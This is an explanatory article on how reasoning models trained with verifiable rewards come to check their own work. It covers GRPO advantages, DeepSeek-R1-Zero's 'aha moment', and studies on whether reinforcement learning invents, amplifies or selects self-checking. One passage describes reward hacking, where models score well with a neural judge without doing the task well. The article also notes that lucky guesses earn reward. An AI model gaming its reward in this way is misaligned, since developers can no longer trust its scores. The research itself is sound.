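# Learned self-verification in reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards

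## Training on verifiable rewards, and the parts of a self-check

Learned self-verification is the tendency of some language models to go back over their own work while they are still producing it. For example, a model solving an equation writes down a result, writes "wait", reworks the last step and sometimes changes it. The behaviour is common in reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward depends on the final answer and its format. The trained models check their work, or at least write as if they do, even though the training does not directly reward checking.

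The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their training methods or their models' full reasoning, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open models. Much of it goes back to DeepSeek-R1, a family of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek announced in January 2025 and later put through peer review at *Nature*. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential". Its training is simple enough to describe step by step.

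### The base model, the trace and the verifier

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next; a program draws one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. A base model is trained only to make this prediction. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind the R1 family, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the data as web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code, and acknowledges that some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The model had therefore seen many worked solutions before it was trained with any reward.

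A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. The model generates it like any other output, with each new token depending on all the text before it. A number written early in the trace therefore serves as input to whatever comes later, and the model can return to it but cannot erase it. The model corrects itself by writing more, and the wrong number stays in the trace along with the new one.

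The verifier is a program outside the model that checks whether an answer is correct. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems, for which a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Solutions to coding problems had to pass a hidden set of tests. The 22,000 science questions were multiple choice. The team left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. It also chose not to use a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems. The team had observed that in large training runs, models find ways to score well with such a judge without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. Matching answers is much harder to exploit in this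 way, but it doesn't check the steps that led to the answer.

In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples solutions and receives a reward when a verifier accepts the final answer. Developers can apply RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This variant is called zero-RL, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an example.

### One training step of R1-Zero

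The step begins with a question inside a fixed template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first thinks and then answers, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. It does not mention checking or reflection. DeepSeek kept it this bare to see what the training would produce by itself.

The model writes 16 separate outputs from this prompt. They differ because a program draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. Each output could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 in the last part of the training run. Each step covers 32 questions, so it produces 512 outputs.

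Rule-based programs then score each output for accuracy and for format (whether the reasoning is inside its tags). The reward r_i of output i is the sum of these two scores, weighted equally.

A raw reward says little until one knows how hard the question was. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), deals with this by comparing each output with the others for the same question. It computes an *advantage*:

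A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards in the group. Suppose that 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and that all 16 have their tags in order. The format reward then adds the same amount to every output and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean, so it is enough to count a correct output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct output gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four positive advantages and the twelve negative ones add up to zero, as they do in every group.

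*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a shortcut for computing the advantage, which is √(wrong/right) for a correct output and −√(right/wrong) for a wrong one, where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the group. The rarer correct outputs are, the larger the advantage each one receives.

| Correct outputs out of 16 | Advantage of a correct output | Advantage of a wrong output | Standard deviation |
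|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

Last comes the update itself. Leaving two safeguards aside, output i moves the parameters in the direction

A_i × Σ_t ∇ log π(token t | question, tokens before t)

Here π is the probability the model gives a token, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make that token more probable at that position. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the output, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO's safeguards limit how far one update can shift a probability and penalise drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

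An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, would have used a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partial output. According to the *Nature* supplement, one drawback is that a model that revises its work may later contradict what it wrote first, so a partial output doesn't reliably predict the final answer.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, the 16 outputs are all right or all wrong, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (If the outputs differ in format, there is still an update, but it concerns the tags.) Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the standard deviation in the last column is exactly the factor that scales a question's update, which is why an evenly split group has the most effect. By their figures, 44% of groups of eight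 are all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

For this training to work, the base model must already sometimes get the right answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that there is "no learning signal whatsoever" if every guess is wrong. On his account, training takes an answer that was already among the model's likely guesses and makes it the most likely one.

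### One score for every token

The advantage A_i is indexed by output, not by token position. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derived from first principles that if the only reward comes at the end, every token in an output receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. *DeepSeekMath* had already included a version with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, but R1-Zero did not use it. *SAEPO* (2026), which proposes a finer division of credit, still describes a single score shared by all tokens as typical of training on outcomes.

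In the earlier group with 4 correct outputs, if one of the four contains a "wait" after which nothing useful happens, that "wait" gets +1.73, the same as the step that solved the problem. If one of the twelve wrong outputs contains a careful check that caught a real slip, but the model made another mistake two lines later, the check gets −0.58.

The training doesn't necessarily make idle "waits" steadily more common. A token that makes no difference to the result appears in right and wrong outputs alike, so over many groups the updates that raise and lower its probability should roughly cancel. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the training signal for a token with little causal influence as large, erratic noise that comes mostly from the other tokens. But the training doesn't directly discourage idle tokens,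 and it may encourage them indirectly. The same parameters produce "wait" both where a useful second look follows and where none does, so reinforcing it where it is useful could also make it more likely where it isn't.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, offer some evidence that training with the uniform score leaves many steps in the trace that contribute little. They had a language model mark the steps that later steps depend on, measured how much each step raised the probability of the right answer, and shifted credit towards steps that rated well on both measures. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, this cut reasoning tokens by 8 to 31% and raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO on four benchmarks. The savings came largely from fewer dead ends, so they are weaker evidence about idle checks.

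R1-Zero's training did not reward self-checks directly, though some later methods do. A check could affect the reward only through the final answer, and the verifier did not assess how the model reached that answer. Wang and colleagues point out that guesses can therefore be rewarded. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random will get about 4 of 16 attempts right, and, as in the worked example, each lucky guess receives the same +1.73 as a reasoned answer would. Multiple-choice questions made up a sizeable part of DeepSeek's training data, though with up to eight options each. Guessing is less of a problem in ordinary mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that over half the problems in a common training set have short answers in a few standard forms, but even when the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10, a blind guess succeeds less than 5% of the time.

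### R1-Zero, R1 and the distilled models

Three kinds of model carry the R1 name, and a "wait" has a different history in each.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero only as described above, for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI also reported that verification and reflection appeared during training, including a much-quoted "aha moment". But the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

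DeepSeek built R1 to fix this. The team collected outputs from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had human annotators and a language model rewrite them in a natural first-person voice. It preferred examples whose reasoning included reflection and verification. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these, then began RLVR with an extra reward for staying in one language. It then fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of them were reasoning traces, which the team produced by sampling several responses to each prompt and discarding the wrong ones. A final round of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards with neural judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the examples R1 learned to copy therefore included checking, and DeepSeek warns in the *Nature* supplement that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects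 the company's own engineering.

The distilled models are smaller Qwen and Llama models, built by other developers, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 samples and did no further training. They learned to write "wait" by imitating R1's text, and no verifier scored their answers during that training. Researchers often use them to study checking because they need less compute to run, but those experiments examine checking that was learned by copying.

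These models don't have access to the verifier when people use them. Bay and Yearick note that the repeated sampling and marking happen during training, not when a user chats with the model. In use, the model normally produces one output, with no reference answer, no group of outputs to compare it with and no reward, and its parameters don't change. If it makes a mistake, it can catch it only through its own further computation.

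### Marker, check, detection, repair

"The model checked its work" can mean several things. In an invented trace, a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes 17 × 24 = 398, then writes "wait", recomputes the product as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408, and replaces 398 with 408.

The word "wait" is the *marker*. It often introduces a re-examination but does not prove that one took place. The recomputation is the *check*. *Detection* is identifying 398 as wrong. Writing 408 is not enough, since a model could write 340 + 68 = 408 and still continue with 398. Replacing 398 with 408 is the *repair*. The check is local if the product is one step in a longer problem and final if the product is the answer to the question.

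Each part can be missing, as these continuations of the same mistake show.

| After "17 × 24 = 398" the model writes | What is missing | Final answer | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait. 340 + 68 = 408, so it is 408." | nothing | 408 | 1 |
| "340 + 68 = 408, so it is 408." | the marker | 408 | 1 |
| "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 398." | the check | 398 | 0 |
| "Wait. 7 × 4 = 28, so it must end in 8. It does." | detection | 398 | 0 |
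| "Wait. 24 is a multiple of 3 and 398 is not. So it is 396." | a correct repair | 396 | 0 |

The last-digit test in the fourth row is valid but too weak to catch the error, because 398 and 408 both end in 8. In the fifth row, the model proves that 398 is wrong, but the test doesn't help it find the right answer, since 396 is also wrong and passes because it is a multiple of 3. A check can also do harm. If the model had first written 408, then "wait", then 340 + 58 = 398, it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

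The reward also does not separate these cases as a teacher would. A trace that reads "408. Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 408" gets a reward of 1, the same as the trace with the real repair. The empty double-check would count as a restatement in Zhou and colleagues' scheme, meaning a step that repeats what the trace has already established, but GRPO has no such category.

Much of the early evidence on self-checking comes from counting markers. The *Nature* supplement tracked ten words through R1-Zero's training, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify" as well as "but" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. This count would include the idle "wait" in the third row but miss the unannounced correction in the second row, which contains none of the ten words.

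In the full trace, the model computes two answers to 17 × 24, 398 and 408, and rejects 398. The trace doesn't contain the reference answer, and the model can't access it after training, so the model must judge the answers by some internal standard. It may be applying the rules of arithmetic as its own standard, or imitating what the verifier accepted during training. Both would favor 408 here, so the trace alone is not enough to tell which it is doing.

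## Emergence: whether reinforcement learning creates the checking or inherits it

DeepSeek took the rise in reflective words during R1-Zero's training as a sign that the model had learned something new. Other researchers replied that the base model already checked its work before reinforcement learning (RL). The dispute tends to conflate three claims. *Invention* means that RL produces checking in a model that did not check before. *Amplification* means that the base model already checks occasionally, and RL makes it check more often. *Selection* means that the model learned the habit from the text it was trained on, and RL keeps or drops it depending on whether it leads to rewarded answers. Amplification and selection can both be true, but selection also predicts that the same RL will give different results after different training text, and that it will sometimes remove a habit.

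Strictly speaking, RL can't invent self-checking, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small, and RL reinforces only what the model samples. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million outputs. A habit that appeared in one output out of 100,000 would have turned up about fifty times even if it never became more common, giving RL examples to reinforce, while a habit that appeared once in a billion outputs would almost certainly never have earned a reward. The claim that RL creates self-checking therefore makes sense only if it means that the habit was so rare in the base model that nobody would credit the model with it.

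### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known evidence is a passage from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate the solution step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

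*DeepSeek-R1* presents the passage as the model learning to rethink. However, in the published excerpt, the algebra before the exclamation is correct, and the text breaks off before the model reaches an answer. The excerpt contains a marker and the start of a check, but it doesn't show the model detecting or repairing an error.

The word counts in the *Nature* supplement are broader evidence. The ten reflective words together rose five- to sevenfold. DeepSeek also tracked "wait" on its own, which was nearly absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek uses "aha moment" to mean this late surge.

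But DeepSeek also changed the training at about that point. At step 8,200 it doubled the maximum output length, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both accuracy and response length to this change. Longer responses have room for more of every word, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplement's counts are not adjusted for length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, on 500 competition problems, R1-Zero's correct responses were on average eight times as long as its base model's correct responses, with the same ratio for incorrect ones. Reflective words might therefore not have become more frequent per line of text, even though their count rose five- to sevenfold. This comparison is rough because the two teams analyzed different outputs. Length alone can also hardly explain why a word that almost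 never appeared became common.

Liu and colleagues also argue that part of the growth in length may come from a bias in GRPO. The version they analyse divides each output's update by the number of tokens in it. Suppose two wrong outputs have the same advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000. Each token in the longer one is pushed down only a quarter as much. The model can therefore drift towards long wrong answers, such as those in which it is stuck and keeps writing "wait, let me try again".

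Logic-RL, a 2025 replication, found that reflective language increased gradually, with no sudden jump. This fits the suspicion that the timing of R1-Zero's surge depended partly on how DeepSeek ran the training.

### Checking before any reward

Most replications of R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, so finding reflection in those base models did not show whether DeepSeek's base model had it too. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 problems with DeepSeek's template and no further training. It produced a fair number of self-reflections. For example, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in the middle of a problem about Pascal's triangle.

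The team left "wait" out of its keyword list because the word gave too many false positives, but kept phrases such as "double-check" and "re-examine". The remaining keywords could still give false positives. For example, one response said to increase a number "and check again", which was just the next step of a search. The team therefore counted only cases that a second language model also classed as reflection. However, it counted a question if at least one of eight responses contained a reflection, so the result shows that the base model sometimes reflected but doesn't give the rate per response.

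R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, which suggests that RL amplified reflection in this pair rather than creating it. Kou and colleagues cite other work on reflective behaviour before RL, including Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), which tested models for reflection during pretraining.

Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses were not reliably more accurate when they contained reflection. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected and sampled 100 responses to each. For nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection may still be useful, since a model may reflect most when its attempt is already going wrong, and the team says reflection could help the model explore during training.

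### Two models and one game

If base models differ in how much they check their work, the same RL should affect them differently. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested this on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, and a player can check any attempt without outside help because the question states the target.

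The team trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical RL for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

A language model then labelled the outputs for four behaviours: verification, backtracking (giving up a failing approach), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed more of all four than either Llama or Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times Qwen's size. During RL, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased along with its score. Llama showed little of either at any point.

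So far this is a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways. To test for a cause, the team changed the models' training before RL. It fine-tuned them on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours, a step the team calls priming. In a separate experiment, it continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages, using one set rich in the four behaviours and another with few of them.

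| What Llama received before RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | about 30% |
| Solutions that included backtracking | large gains, up to or beyond Qwen's level |
| Wrong solutions showing the same behaviours | same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of matching length | about 30–35% |
| Web text rich in the behaviours | about Qwen's level |
| Web text with few of the behaviours | limited gains |

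The placeholder tokens rule out the possibility that Llama only needed longer responses. The comparison of web texts is also fair, because both sets had 8.3 million tokens and the same model rewrote both into the same question-and-answer format.

The most surprising result came from priming Llama with wrong solutions. Any checking in these examples had failed to produce the right answer, yet Llama learned as much from the later RL as it did after priming with correct solutions. Apparently it first needed the habit of going back over an attempt, and could then improve through RL because the verifier rewarded the attempts where that habit worked.

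When models were primed with all four behaviours, RL strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. Those two survived when the priming examples combined them only with backtracking, so whether RL kept them depended on which other behaviours were available. This is consistent with RL selecting among behaviours the model already has. The main limits are that the experiments used small models and a single game, and that the game displays the target, which makes it unusually favourable to checking.

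### Rewards that carry no information

Training a model on deliberately faulty rewards is one way to find out how much of its improvement comes from the verifier. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Rulin Shao and colleagues were the first to show that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can gain substantially in accuracy from random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. A random reward gives each output 1 or 0 on a coin toss. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third rewards every output that matches the model's most common wrong answer.

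Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are good, and over many groups the advantages assigned to any one habit should average out to zero, so something else must raise the score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training with random rewards and clipping (GRPO's limit on the size of an update) as mainly changing entropy, which is how widely the model's choices spread. If the spread narrows, the model gives its most likely answer more often, and accuracy rises on problems where that answer is right.

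Some apparent gains from RL may instead reflect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable RL results to data contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems in training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that RL can trigger recall of memorised answers, and it treats questions as leaked if a model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards.

These findings concern accuracy, not checking, and the best-known case comes from a single family of models. But much of what is known about RL on base models comes from the Qwen2.5 family, which Liu and colleagues suspect had already trained on question-and-answer text. If checking increases while such a model trains, that alone is weak evidence that the verifier caused the increase. A second run with a random reward would help, because an increase caused by the verifier should not appear there.

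### Tracing the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues borrowed their approach from historical linguistics and tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted how often the word appeared per thousand tokens. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens, as near-absence.

Eighteen zero-RL runs started from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models, with up to 32 billion parameters, that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero had the largest gain the team describes, from 10.8% to 91.4%, and wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. In the team's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it. When those models began a sentence with a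 word from the team's list of revision markers, it was almost always "however".

In this study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rises from 16.9% to 76.0%. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model, on a benchmark of the same name, just by leaving out the prompt template and always taking the most probable token. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to handle a prompt format, which doesn't test whether hard reasoning needs "wait".

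The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL the rate was 0.29 per thousand tokens, more than a hundred times higher, and most uses looked like real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe stayed just below the threshold. Kou and colleagues suggest that the behavior was already latent in the smaller base model, whose pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data, but they could not establish whether that data contained reasoning traces.

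R1-Zero may be another such case. Its base model could produce "wait", as the Pascal's triangle example shows, yet the word was nearly absent early in the run and common at the end. R1-Zero is about twenty times the size of the largest model in the 18 runs, and Kou and colleagues say they did not test RL at frontier scale.

OLMo-3 provides the clearest evidence of which training stage introduces the word, because the Allen Institute for AI released versions of the model from intermediate stages. After pretraining, OLMo-3 went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that included reasoning traces.

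| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.7 |

The word "wait" became about a hundred times more common during mid-training, before any RL. Zero-RL then multiplied its frequency by about two and a half. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has a similar effect to mid-training. Of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces from a base that didn't use "wait", 13 began using it.

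RL does not always make an inherited marker more frequent. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, without the penalty for drifting from a reference model. After 400 steps, their model wrote "wait" 0.81 times as often as the base, while the institute's model wrote it 1.58 times as often as the base.

In another experiment, the team taught a small Qwen model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with the word, and then applied RL. Before RL, the model wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps, the word appeared zero times in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so RL might have removed the word simply by favouring shorter responses, but the word also disappeared when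 the team raised the limit.

This looks like the opposite of what happened on Countdown, where planted backtracking survived and grew, but the planted material was different. Claude's Countdown solutions contained failed attempts and new attempts that replaced them. In the Qwen experiment, "Wait," only opened sentences in solutions that were already correct, and the team could replace it with "Next," or delete it without affecting the solution. RL again acted by selection, keeping a habit that helped reach the answer and removing a word that didn't, although the two experiments also differ in model, task and algorithm.

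### A planted error

Counting revision markers such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" doesn't show whether a model writes them in response to mistakes, so Kou and colleagues built an injected-error test. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and the team recorded whether a revision marker appeared within the next two sentences. They counted a marker as a hit after the error and as a false alarm after the correct version.

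Two numbers summarise the results, and both come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve; z is 0 at a rate of 0.5, positive at higher rates and negative at lower ones. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is zero if the marker appears equally often after both. The criterion c measures how readily the marker appears overall, and a lower c means it appears more readily.

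Suppose a model writes a marker after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps. Then z(0.6) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84, so d′ ≈ 0.25 + 0.84 ≈ 1.1 and c ≈ 0.3. A model that writes the marker after 80% of errors and 40% of correct steps also has a d′ of about 1.1, but its c is about −0.3, so it catches more errors only because it writes the marker more often.

| Model | d′ before RL | d′ after RL | c before RL | c after RL |
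|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL from the base | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, RL after fine-tuning | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, RL after fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Before any reward, the base model's sensitivity was already above zero, meaning it was more likely to write a marker after an error than after a correct step, so its markers were already more than a verbal habit. Zero-RL then nearly doubled the sensitivity. For "wait" alone, hits rose from 47.1% to 73.7% and false alarms from 19.9% to 25.4%. Kou and colleagues had predicted that RL would loosen the link between marker and error, as words in human languages lose meaning through heavy use, but their data showed the opposite.

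This is the best evidence here that RL itself contributes to the checking. More "waits" alone would have raised hits and false alarms together and left d′ about the same. But the evidence comes from one training run and one kind of mistake. In the models that were fine-tuned before RL, the alarm changed little, perhaps because fine-tuning had already produced much of it.

Even a marker in the right place may also not correct an error. On one problem that the OLMo-3 base model and its RL-trained successor both solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the successor wrote it 36 times in a trace only somewhat longer. The additional uses included "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates something already correct.

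### From the word to the habit

Kou and colleagues state that they measured a word, not the behaviour. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" midway through training. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. A count of verbal checks would fall at that point, even though the model must still have been comparing each result with the target in some way.

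Model families also use different words for checking. Liu and colleagues found "double-check" and "re-examine" mostly in Qwen2.5 models and "think again" in Llama models, which they attributed to differences in pretraining data. So although "wait" was absent from 17 runs, most of them on Qwen models, those models may still have checked their work. Nor does "wait" always indicate reflection. When ten annotators judged samples from OLMo-3, they found reflection in 2 of 27 uses of the word from pretraining and 15 of 27 from mid-training.

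Labelling the behaviour directly with a language model can also be unreliable. In a blind test on 60 sentences, the annotators found that the share containing a revision rose from 1.3% in the OLMo-3 base to 15.9% late in zero-RL. One automated judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled text from the base model as revisions where the annotators did not. A second judge's labels agreed with the annotators'. The Countdown study also used automated labels, but its main results are game scores, which do not depend on them.

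The origin of the word "wait" is therefore weaker evidence about the origin of checking than the title *Inherited, Not Invented* suggests. Still, a surge of "wait" during RL is poor evidence of a new ability, since the word usually comes from training data and a model can improve a great deal without it. The Countdown experiments are better evidence about the checking habit itself, because the researchers changed the training text and the outcome of RL changed with it. Together the two studies favour selection, although the injected-error test suggests that RL may also make a crude, inherited ability to detect errors more accurate.

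### Zero-RL at a trillion parameters

The strongest recent claim of emergence comes from a much larger model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China and Ant Group applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a trillion-parameter model. After the first stage of RL, it scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, against 65.3% for a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way. The paper reports that self-verification emerged spontaneously, along with a humanlike tone, numbered steps, parallel lines of reasoning and "context anxiety", and concludes that large-scale training makes hand-designed reasoning techniques redundant.

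Tang and colleagues describe a more modest mechanism than "spontaneously" suggests. They divide training into a phase of "discovery", which unlocks dormant pathways in the base model, and a longer phase of "sharpening". They also chose their algorithm because reasoning tokens have very low probabilities in the base model and need strong amplification. On this description, the base model could already produce these tokens and RL made them common, which is amplification in the sense used above.

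Parts of the training also encouraged long responses. In the first stage, the team left out the division by length so that longer correct responses carried more weight, and it doubled the permitted length every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. It then started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on the shortest correct traces from that stage, after the model had cut passages it classified as redundant. The checking in later outputs was therefore partly learned by imitating these edited traces.

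A smaller experiment in the same paper compared response limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens for the 104-billion-parameter model. The higher limit produced much longer responses but hardly any more reward. This is relevant to R1-Zero's late surge because any increase in "wait" that follows a change in the limit may be part of extra text that contributes little.

Kou and colleagues ask anyone who reports an "aha moment" to state how often, if at all, the base model already writes the marker. The equivalent figures for the trillion-parameter model would be how often Ling-2.5-1T-Base checks its work before RL and how often those checks respond to a planted error.

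## Checks during reasoning: how often they find and repair errors

The injected-error test showed that a "wait" is more likely after a planted mistake than after a correct step. In ordinary use, however, the mistakes are the model's own, and a "wait" helps only if the model then repairs the error. Final checks rarely change the answer, while local checks earlier in the trace seem to help more, although the evidence for their effect is less direct.

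### After the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems from each of eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Some of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning and others were distilled. A separate language model identified each line in the traces that stated an answer to the question, and a program marked these candidate answers right or wrong. People reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%.

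The team calls the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. A reflection is *confirmatory* if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and *corrective* if a wrong answer becomes right. It can also change a right answer to a wrong one or replace one wrong answer with another. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and usually fewer than 2% were corrective.

These percentages make the checks look worse than they are. Between 62% and 89% of first answers were already right, depending on the model, and a check on a right answer should confirm it. The team also told the extracting model to record every restatement of an answer, so two consecutive lines that give the same result count as a confirmatory reflection even if the reasoning model checked nothing in between.

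Comparing the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer is more informative. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B gained the most, going from 81.2% to 84.7%. Reflection therefore reduced its errors by a little under a fifth, even after counting the right answers it made wrong. For the other seven models, the reduction was between about 7% and 17%.

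This gain requires many extra tokens. Kang and colleagues state that models generated 16.8 to 47.8% of their tokens after the first answer, although the averages in their appendix give about 15 to 41%. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens and lost 3.8 points of accuracy, which is close to the loss that the comparison of first and final answers would predict.

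The models did not reflect most on the benchmarks where they made the most mistakes. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, the easiest set, and 4.3 on the much harder AIME 2024. The gains also varied considerably between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Traces per problem | Average gain after the first answer (points) | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
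| AIME 2024 | 30 | 32 | 0.6 | −1.2 to 2.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 32 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| AMC | 83 | 4 | 0.6 | −2.1 to 2.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 675 | 1 | 6.0 | 3.4 to 8.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.6 to 5.6 |

One possible reason is that the answers take different forms. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while the last two sets also ask for answers such as expressions and intervals. A first candidate there may have the right content but be incomplete or badly written, and the program would mark it wrong. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore only complete or reformat the answer.

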